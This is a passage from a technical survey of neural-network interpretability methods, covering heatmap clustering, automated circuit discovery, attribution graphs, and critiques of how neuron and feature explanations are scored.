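3. Link similar maps and look for groups with few links between them (spectral clustering).
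4. Check how distinct the groups are. The clustering produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two neighbours in the list indicates well-separated groups.
5. Show the groups to a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to horse pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which is not a neural network. SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted a tag in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the team removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the picture a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

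The team had already found the tag by reading individual heat maps, so the horses were a test with a known answer. The team used SpRAy to make a new discovery in a neural network trained on the same kind of pictures. This network only accepts square images, so the team had padded the photographs at the edges. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Nobody had noticed this while inspecting heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the network used it.

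SpRAy groups heat maps by where they are hottest, and a person has to work out what the images show there. It put the tags in portrait and landscape pictures into separate groups, although the classifier was doing the same thing in both. Two different objects in the same corner could end up in one group. The groups are no more reliable than the heat maps, some of which barely depend on the model's weights.

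Position matters less for data in tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) describes GAM, a method for grouping attributions for such data. GAM converts each decision's attributions into percentages, ignoring their signs, and ranks the columns by percentage. The distance between two decisions is the sum of wᵢ × wⱼ over all pairs of columns i and j that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Here wᵢ is column i's percentage in one decision multiplied by its percentage in the other.

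Suppose income, debt and age have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one loan applicant. If a second applicant's weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, income and debt have swapped, and the distance between the two attributions is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03. If the second applicant's weights are instead 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, only debt and age have swapped, and the distance is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. Disagreements about important columns therefore increase the distance far more. GAM divides the decisions into a chosen number of groups and presents each group's size and most central attribution.

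In a test on 2,000 artificial cases, half depended on column A and half on column B. Using attributions from LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 cases, with 93 percent of the weight on A in one and 95 percent on B in the other. With Integrated Gradients, which compares an input with a neutral baseline, the groups had 610 and 1,390 cases, and their sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. A neat set of groups may therefore reflect the attribution method more than the network. Because GAM ignores the signs of attributions, it can also group an applicant helped by a high income with one hurt by a low income.

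### Searching for a circuit

A heat map covers only the input, while a circuit also includes the parts of the network that carried the information. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They choose a behaviour and inputs that produce it, decide which parts of the network to treat as nodes, and test the connections between nodes one at a time. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the testing.

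One of their examples is the greater-than task. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. The contrasting sentence has a start year ending in 01, so almost any number can follow. ACDC uses the two kinds of sentence like this:

1. Run the model on the contrasting sentences and store the signal on every connection.
2. Take the whole network as the first version of the circuit, and begin at the output.
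3. Replace the signal on one connection into the current node with the stored signal.
4. Measure how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the node's other connections, then move to earlier nodes until none are left.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If G(t) is the full model's probability for token t and H(t) is the reduced model's, then:

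D(G‖H) = Σ G(t) × ln[G(t) ÷ H(t)]

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and replacing the first signal changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance rises from 0 to about 0.09. ACDC keeps the connection if τ is 0.05 and removes it if τ is 0.1.

At the chosen level of detail, GPT-2 Small has 32,000 connections, and ACDC kept 68 of them for the greater-than task. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in the published circuit.

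ACDC was less reliable in other tests. The published circuit for the Mary and John task contains attention heads that work against the correct answer. ACDC missed these heads when it scored connections by how much they favoured that answer, and found them only at very low thresholds when it used the distance described above. On two tiny networks built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced signals with those from contrasting inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the result also depended on the order in which it tested connections.

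The team also ran the search on networks they had reset, which could no longer do the task. Two rival methods still found subgraphs that matched these networks' outputs fairly well, which suggests that these methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC has to rerun the model for each connection it tests. In 2023 Neel Nanda described a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a signal from the slope of the output:

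estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the signal on the original input, a′ is the signal on the contrasting input, and m is the measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. The slope, ∂m/∂a, is the gradient of m with respect to a. One run on each input gives all the signals, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the formula to connections and removes those with the smallest estimated effects.

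The estimate is exact only if m changes in a straight line. Suppose m = max(0, a), the rule that many neurons follow:

| Original signal | Contrasting signal | True effect | Attribution patching | Slope averaged along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −4 | −1 | −5 | −1 |

In the second row, the slope at −1 is zero, so the formula misses the effect. In the third, the formula extends the fall in m below zero, although m stops there. The last column averages the slope over all values between the two signals, as Integrated Gradients does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that Hanna and colleagues added this step to make the resulting circuits more faithful. Averaging requires several backward passes instead of one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses the rate at which the slope changes.

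Attribution patching can also miss connections that back each other up. Suppose m = min(1, a + b), where the signals a and b are both 1 and the contrasting input would make both 0. Either signal alone is enough to keep m at 1, so the slope of m with respect to each is zero, and the method may remove both connections. ACDC would remove the first connection but keep the second, because removing it as well would change m.

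Despite these errors, Syed and colleagues found that, on average, their method matched published circuits better than ACDC and other earlier methods did. But people had found those circuits by hand, and the Mary and John circuit alone has 1,041 connections. Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones.

### Grading a circuit

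Researchers can avoid relying on published circuits by testing whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. They ablate everything outside it, usually by fixing each activation at its average over a dataset, and measure what is left. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with the full model − m with nothing)

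completeness = (m with the circuit removed − m with nothing) ÷ (m with the full model − m with nothing)

Suppose a model's logit for "are" is 5 higher than its logit for "is", and 1 higher when every part of the model is ablated. If the difference is 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. The ideal values are 1 and 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

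The second score, completeness, shows whether the circuit is missing backup routes. If two routes can each produce the behaviour and the circuit contains only one of them, faithfulness is 1. But the other route still works when the circuit is removed, so completeness is also 1, which is its worst value.

The whole network would score perfectly on both measures, so a circuit should also be minimal, containing only the parts necessary for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues approximate this by counting connections. If two circuits reproduce the output equally well, the one with fewer connections is less likely to contain irrelevant parts.

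*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, combines circuit size and faithfulness into one grade. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), each submission contains circuits of several sizes, or importance scores from which to build them. The grade is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method does well if its small circuits are already faithful. Attribution methods and methods that train a set of on-off switches for the network's parts performed best on MIB. In the shared task, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions improved results.

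Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Setting activations to zero, for instance, can put the model in a state that no real input produces. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested small, reasonable variations in the ablation method on published circuits, including the one for the Mary and John task, and found that these often changed the scores significantly. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore means little without the ablation method, and scores from different papers may not be comparable.

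### Attribution graphs

A circuit can be faithful and still be hard to put into words, especially if its nodes are whole layers of neurons that each do many things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use features as nodes. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the method and repeats it on GPT-2 Small:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict what the neuron layers will output from what goes into them. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and every later one.
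2. Replace the neurons with these features for one prompt. Add whatever the features got wrong as separate "error nodes", so that the output still matches the original model's.
3. Compute how much each node contributes to later nodes and to the likeliest next tokens.
4. Remove the least influential nodes.
5. Read the remaining features' activating examples and group similar features into "supernodes", such as "Texas".

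Software does the first four steps, and a person usually does the fifth, which can take one to two hours per graph according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). At 1,800 working hours a year, a researcher would need about seven months to just over a year to annotate 1,000 graphs.

A graph describes only one prompt. Goodfire traced "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", skipped the grouping, and hand-picked features with clear meanings from among the most influential. The feature with the largest effect on "18" promotes numbers above about 12, which fits a war that began in 1711. But when Goodfire varied the start year, the numbers the feature promoted showed no clear dependence on it. The feature could promote 62 even when the start year ended in 90. Someone labeling the feature from the graph alone might naturally choose "greater than the start year",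 which would be wrong for other prompts. Neurons that earlier researchers had found in the same model do adjust to the start year.

### Tracing neurons directly

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and reconstruct a layer's computation imperfectly, so Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits could be built from ordinary neurons instead. Earlier comparisons had favoured features over neurons, but mostly measured a layer's output, which mixes its neurons together. Using each neuron's own activation made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

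The team closed the remaining gap with RelP, a variant of attribution patching. For a given input, RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, then multiplies slopes by changes in activation as before. It needs one backward pass, while the team's version of Integrated Gradients used ten. On sentences such as "The parents", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "are" and not "is", about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is about as few nodes as with sparse autoencoder features.

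The connections were harder to reduce. Among the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. Using Transluce's automatic descriptions, the team hand-picked 23 neurons with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found using features in a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

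Selecting 23 of the 257 neurons that an automatic search found does not show what the other 234 do. An explanation that fits those 23 may be incomplete.

### Grouping and naming the parts

Two 2026 projects try to automate the part researchers still do by hand. The first, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), groups neurons by what they do in the circuit. For each neuron, it computes how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It groups neurons only if both sets of numbers are similar, so two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin" usually end up in different groups.

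The input scores cover the whole prompt because nearby words are often not enough to explain a neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained it well only in the first three layers.

ADAG next has language models describe each group's inputs and outputs and scores the descriptions by simulation. On eight groups that people had selected for the Dallas question, the model's descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and an expert's averaged 0.78. For outputs, the model averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The model's advantage on outputs is probably inflated, because the scorer chose the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

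When ADAG ran on the whole set of capital questions, switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the Dallas answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. The labels therefore predicted what switching off each group would do. ADAG also found groups of neurons that affect whether the model gives harmful medical advice.

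Patel and colleagues use a simpler method on attribution graphs from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five examples that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or corrects groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

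The team used two tests to compare its groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs. In one, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated a feature in the group.

| Who made the groups | Correct feature descriptions | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
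| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. People may group features by their role in the graph, even if the descriptions look different. On the second test, which uses real text, GPT-5 mini and people did about equally well.

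The method found a group for the middle step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. However, these questions have an obvious middle step to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. The method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections, all of which people can use.

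Automated annotation also lets researchers look for interesting graphs without knowing in advance what they contain. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 choose ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the model had to continue "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the total number of interesting graphs is unknown.

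Software now does most of the searching, but people still choose the behaviour, the inputs and the threshold. In ADAG they also set the number of groups, which was 64 for the capital questions. The names come either from people or from the same explainers that label single units, which miss the same things here. Transluce's explainer had described one neuron in the Dallas circuit as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals. The neuron's part in the decision became clear only when Arora and colleagues turned it down and the model began answering with the state in most of the 50 questions.

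## What the scores measure

ADAG's labels for groups of neurons earned simulation scores of about 0.8, which readers may take as a sign that the labels are right. Researchers also use explanation scores to compare whole methods. One test in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, scores explanations by the share of correct answers in detection.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses this number to measure interpretability, and *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, treats SAEBench's results as ground truth. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons per layer, only eight of which can fire at a time. Its neurons scored 0.866 on a similar test, while those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605. The team concludes that the sparse model's neurons are substantially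 easier to interpret.

All of these comparisons assume that better explanations get higher scores and that little else affects the result.

### High scores for wrong explanations

Huang and colleagues checked OpenAI's best explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They picked 300 at random and tested each in two directions. For a neuron explained as "days of the week", GPT-3.5 listed words that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. This gives two measures:

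precision = (fitting words that activate the neuron) ÷ (all fitting words tested)

recall = (activating words that fit) ÷ (all activating words tested)

Precision averaged 0.64, meaning that on average more than a third of the words an explanation covered did not activate its neuron. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Recall averaged 0.50, meaning that on average half of the words that activated a neuron were not covered by its explanation.

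Huang and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. GPT-4's explanations averaged an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 when neurons were paired with explanations at random, so the explanations did contain information. Across the 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the better ones. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

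OpenAI could reply that a score of 0.8 was meant to cover only a neuron's strongest responses. The test counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. This makes the recall test strict but the precision test lenient, because even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted in the explanation's favour.

The team also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers in the way their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and compared three ways of choosing which neurons to replace:

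- Neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept had about as much effect as random neurons on most tasks. They did somewhat better on numbers.
- Random neurons set the baseline.
- Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had much more effect than either.

This test goes beyond what OpenAI promised, since OpenAI's explanations cover only what triggers a neuron. Single neurons may also be the wrong units, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing just one neuron changed the answer. But the third method chose from the same neurons and found some that mattered. It had the advantage of using the test inputs, so the gap between it and the explanations probably overstates how badly the explanations did. Even so, using these explanations to choose which neurons to edit would have worked little better than choosing at random.

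Some errors come from how the explanations are worded. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether a neuron described this way should fire on "lasagne", so two scorers could both follow the explanation and make opposite predictions.

### High scores for an untrained network

An explanation can also be accurate without revealing anything that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test that Adebayo's team had used on heat maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

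- In two versions, random numbers replaced the trained weights. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input and output.
- Another version was the model as it stood before any training.
- A control version kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "dog" had nothing in common.

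Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team graded the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The smallest randomised models scored lower than their trained counterparts. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken's team that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

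A random network can have features that are easy to explain because it still processes each token consistently. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists which of many rare properties are present and D assigns each property a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for a token such as "security". The explanation "the word 'security'" is then correct, and its high score is justified.

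The trained models did contain something that the random ones lacked. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "security" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and high scores, so one explanation covered many different words. In the randomised models, features that fired on more tokens generally had worse explanations, a difference that the average fuzzing score does not show.

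Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score does not show that a network has learned abstract concepts, since simple features can produce one too. They tested one family of models with one explainer, and repeated the experiment with several random seeds only on the smallest model. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

EleutherAI's untrained autoencoder scored close to chance, which is compatible with Heap and colleagues' result. EleutherAI randomised the autoencoder and kept a trained subject model, while Heap and colleagues randomised the subject model and trained the autoencoder, so a method can pass either check and fail the other.

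### High scores without an explanation

Chen asked how well a simple rule could score without using the explanation or the meaning of the text. The answer depends on how the test texts were put together, and several public pipelines produced texts containing clues that such a rule could use.

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small. Activating texts are usually 17 tokens long, cut so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the ninth, or centre, token. The marks in these texts therefore almost always include it. In the other texts, the program picks positions from a random sequence that restarts each time, so the marks repeatedly fall in the same places and almost never on the centre token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 random features. The language models that scored the same texts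 averaged 0.838.

The number of marks is a second clue. Activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and the others 3.6, so counting them is almost as good as checking the centre. The clues differ between pipelines:

| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the number of marks differs from that in non-activating texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
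| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | The same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, EleutherAI's library | "Yes" if one particular position has no mark | 0.978 | not measured |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first four rows give balanced accuracy and the last gives a correlation. The delphi library marks the same position in every non-activating text but in only 4.3 percent of activating texts. The rule therefore rejects all non-activating texts and accepts 95.7 percent of activating ones, and the average of these two rates is a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

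The order of the texts is a different clue in OpenAI's top-and-random data, because the files list the strongly activating texts first. Knowing which texts activate a neuron can raise the score a lot, even without knowing which words do. Suppose the true activations are 0 and 8 on the two tokens of one text, and 0 and 0 on those of another. A scorer that predicts 1 for both tokens of the first text and 0 for both tokens of the second gets a correlation of 0.58. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, a rule that predicts activity on the first five texts scored 0.227, while GPT-4, which had the explanations, scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not know the order of the texts, so it could not have used this rule, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 requires little skill at finding the right words.

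#### How far the result goes

Chen's paper is a preprint, and some of its numbers depend on which tokens had marks. Neuronpedia does not store this, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code that probably produced them. If the program had instead placed the marks in non-activating texts at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks fall. The Gemma result covers 12 features, and Chen thought of the rule for OpenAI's data after seeing that data.

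Even if a clue is usable, the scorers may not have used it. For each of three language models, Chen found 16 texts on which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. In 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre token had no mark, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. All three models correctly rejected the other five. The models therefore mostly ignored the clue, although 16 texts are too few to settle the matter. Their accuracy was higher on features where counting marks worked well. They may have been counting marks, or features that fire sharply may be easier both for the models and for the counting method.

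Chen then tested whether the position clue changes which features score best. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. Chen cut new passages from ordinary text at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev's average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the two sets of scores ranked 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The new passages were also longer and included more random text, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. The test could also have missed a smaller effect on the rankings. In trials on artificial rankings, it detected an effect only when the clue supplied at least 60 percent of the score.

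The risk is greater for a scorer trained on texts with such clues. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts, and it scored 0.526 on new features. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the randomly cut passages, the first model's score fell to 0.193. Transluce fine-tuned its own scorer on different data, but the same comparison would be worth making there.

The explanations helped on the randomly cut passages. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen swapped them between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 under the same two conditions. Most of Jev's score came from finding the right words within a passage, which is what a simulation score should measure.

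### Scores that change with the settings

Even a pipeline without clues leaves many choices open, such as which collection of text to use and which examples to draw from it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the researchers changed one such choice at a time and scored the same features again. Their four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's high activations occur only for the described concept. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

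ICC = (variance between features) ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If scores differ a lot from feature to feature but each feature keeps roughly the same score, the ICC is close to 1. The team treats values above 0.75 as good and below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for the language model Pythia-160M, where estimates slightly below zero mean no consistency at all:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
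|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation or detection scores, as one would hope. Drawing different examples from the same collection, however, greatly changed which features scored highest. For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists from two draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. With about 250 features, two random top-ten lists would share 0.4 features on average. The explanations remained similar in wording and meaning, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

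A feature's score can reasonably differ between collections with different content. For example, a feature that responds to legal terms will score differently on computer code. But scores were also inconsistent between two general collections of web text, where small samples are a likelier cause. Each collection contained only 320,000 tokens, compared with 10 million in EleutherAI's pipeline, so there were few examples of rare features. The ICC also falls when all features have similar scores, even if each feature's score is fairly stable.

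Fuzzing had the worst ICC overall, although it agreed best with human ratings in EleutherAI's study. These findings are compatible because EleutherAI compared fuzzing with people's ratings of one fixed set of explanations, while the ICC measures whether a second run would give the same scores.

The average over many features was much steadier. On Pythia-160M, detection averaged between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections. A large gap between averages, like the one Korznikov and colleagues report, is therefore unlikely to come from the random draw. They also examined 20 of their neurons by hand and found that each responded to a specific concept. Smaller gaps are less reliable. In simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. One type had a moderate lead over another on simulation and none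 on fuzzing. A benchmark that ranks types of autoencoder by one score from one draw may therefore be ranking noise, and such scores are even less reliable for picking the ten best features for further study.

### Formulas that cannot detect a wrong label

Part of the problem is how the scores are calculated. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

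| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, while "dog" has perfect precision because every image of a dog activates the neuron. Of the three scores, only intersection over union (IoU) identifies the correct label.

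Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that any formula should pass. In the missing labels test, they start from the correct label, delete half of the places where it applies, and check that the score drops. In the extra labels test, they check that the score also drops when the label is too general.

A formula can give a high score to an explanation that misses half of a unit's behaviour, because most inputs do not activate the unit. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly on 10 of 1,000 texts and does not fire on the rest. An explanation that covers exactly those 10 texts scores 1 on both IoU and AUC. If it covers only five of them, its IoU falls to 0.5, but its AUC falls only to 0.997. AUC compares each covered text with each of the other 995, and 990 of those do not activate the unit.

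Of 18 formulas, five passed both tests: IoU, F1, cosine similarity, correlation, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Several measures common in this field failed, including AUC and the difference in average activation, the two that CoSy uses. Recall alone also failed, and this is what researchers measure when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. Correlation passed on a representative sample of inputs but failed on OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts.

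The older results still have some value despite these failures. An AUC near 0.5 still counts against a label, even though an AUC near 1 cannot confirm that the label is complete. Correlation on representative texts is also hard to use for units that rarely fire. Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score does not show whether the explainer, the unit or the scorer is at fault. *FADE* (2025) replaces the single score with four. Clarity evaluates the description itself, responsiveness measures whether the feature reacts to the described concept, purity measures whether it reacts to other things, and faithfulness measures whether it has the expected effect on the model's output. For example, a feature with high responsiveness and low purity may be polysemantic, or its description may be too narrow.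 According to *FADE*, methods that rely on one measure, such as simulation, often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions.

DECODE, the system by Kim and colleagues that compares three explainers, goes on to sort features into five categories, each of which calls for a different response:

- Well-explained features need no further work.
- In features with missed syntax, the explanations leave out a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix.
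- In features with missed context, they leave out a topic or tone. For both kinds of omission, a researcher can ask for a new explanation.
- Features with noisy activation respond to texts that have nothing in common, so no explanation will help.
- Incoherent splitting means that two features divide one concept arbitrarily, for instance by each responding to some mathematical terms and not others. The remedy is to retrain the autoencoder.

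None of the scores discussed so far can detect incoherent splitting, because each is calculated for one feature at a time and each half may look clear. DECODE checks pairs of similar features first. People label a small sample, and a classifier extends their labels to the rest, which assumes that features with similar scores and explanations have similar faults. Three experts used the system on 16,384 features. These features have no known correct explanations, so the experts' verdicts remain human judgements.

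### A protocol for testing explanations

Five checks can show how informative a score is. They work best when the test texts come from several random draws, have activations at varying positions, and were not shown to the explainer. Chen found that delphi showed the explainer 10 of each feature's 50 test examples.

1. Shuffle the explanations. Give each unit the explanation of another unit and score it again on the same texts. If the score barely falls, it depends on something other than the explanation.
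2. Find the best explanation-free rule. Try rules based on position, the number of marks and the order of the texts, and publish the best result next to the scorer's. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every such rule and drops to their level or below when the explanations are shuffled. To remove the clue from fuzzing marks, one can copy the marks in each non-activating text from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. By Chen's calculation no rule based on the marks alone could then beat chance, though nobody has yet built such a test set.
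3. Repeat the analysis on a random network. Train a new autoencoder on a copy of the subject model with random weights. If the scores match, look for features that a random network does not produce, such as ones that respond to many different words with a shared meaning.
4. Add near misses, also called hard negatives, to the test texts. Suppose one explainer scores 0.90 with random negatives and 0.60 with hard ones, while another scores 0.86 and 0.78. The first would win on a benchmark that uses random negatives, but the second writes more precise explanations.
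5. Intervene on the unit, if the explanation makes a claim about what the unit does. Change its activation and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

Interventions on features need some care. An autoencoder reconstructs the subject model's state imperfectly, so if a researcher replaces the state with an edited reconstruction, part of any change in the output comes from the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the part that belongs to the feature:

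h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original state, D contains the features' directions, and z and z′ are the activations before and after the edit. To switch off a feature whose activation is 5, the researcher subtracts 5 times its direction from h and changes nothing else. As a control, the researcher makes a change of the same size in another direction. Measuring unrelated outputs shows whether the edit just damaged the model.

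An edit can change a model's answer without showing how the model usually produces that answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edit worked by activating a route the model does not normally use. Backup routes can also hide the effect of a feature the model does use, so a researcher who sees no effect should try switching off the features that could take its place.

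## How much of a network has been explained

To say how much of a network they have explained, researchers have to judge many units and report the share that pass. The published shares run from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. They come from different networks, different units and different pass marks:

| Share | Network | What researchers counted | What a unit had to do to count |
|---|---|---|---|
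| 0.3 to 0.6% | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | Have an explanation with a simulation score of at least 0.8 |
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Be interpretable by the 2023 project's most generous measure |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | Have one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | Have one main job, possibly with related offshoots |

The first row comes from the two published counts of neurons with high simulation scores, about 1,000 and about 1,700. The second row is a figure Cammarata gives for the same OpenAI project. That figure corresponds to about 5,200 neurons, so the choice of measure alone changed the 2023 result by a factor of three to five.

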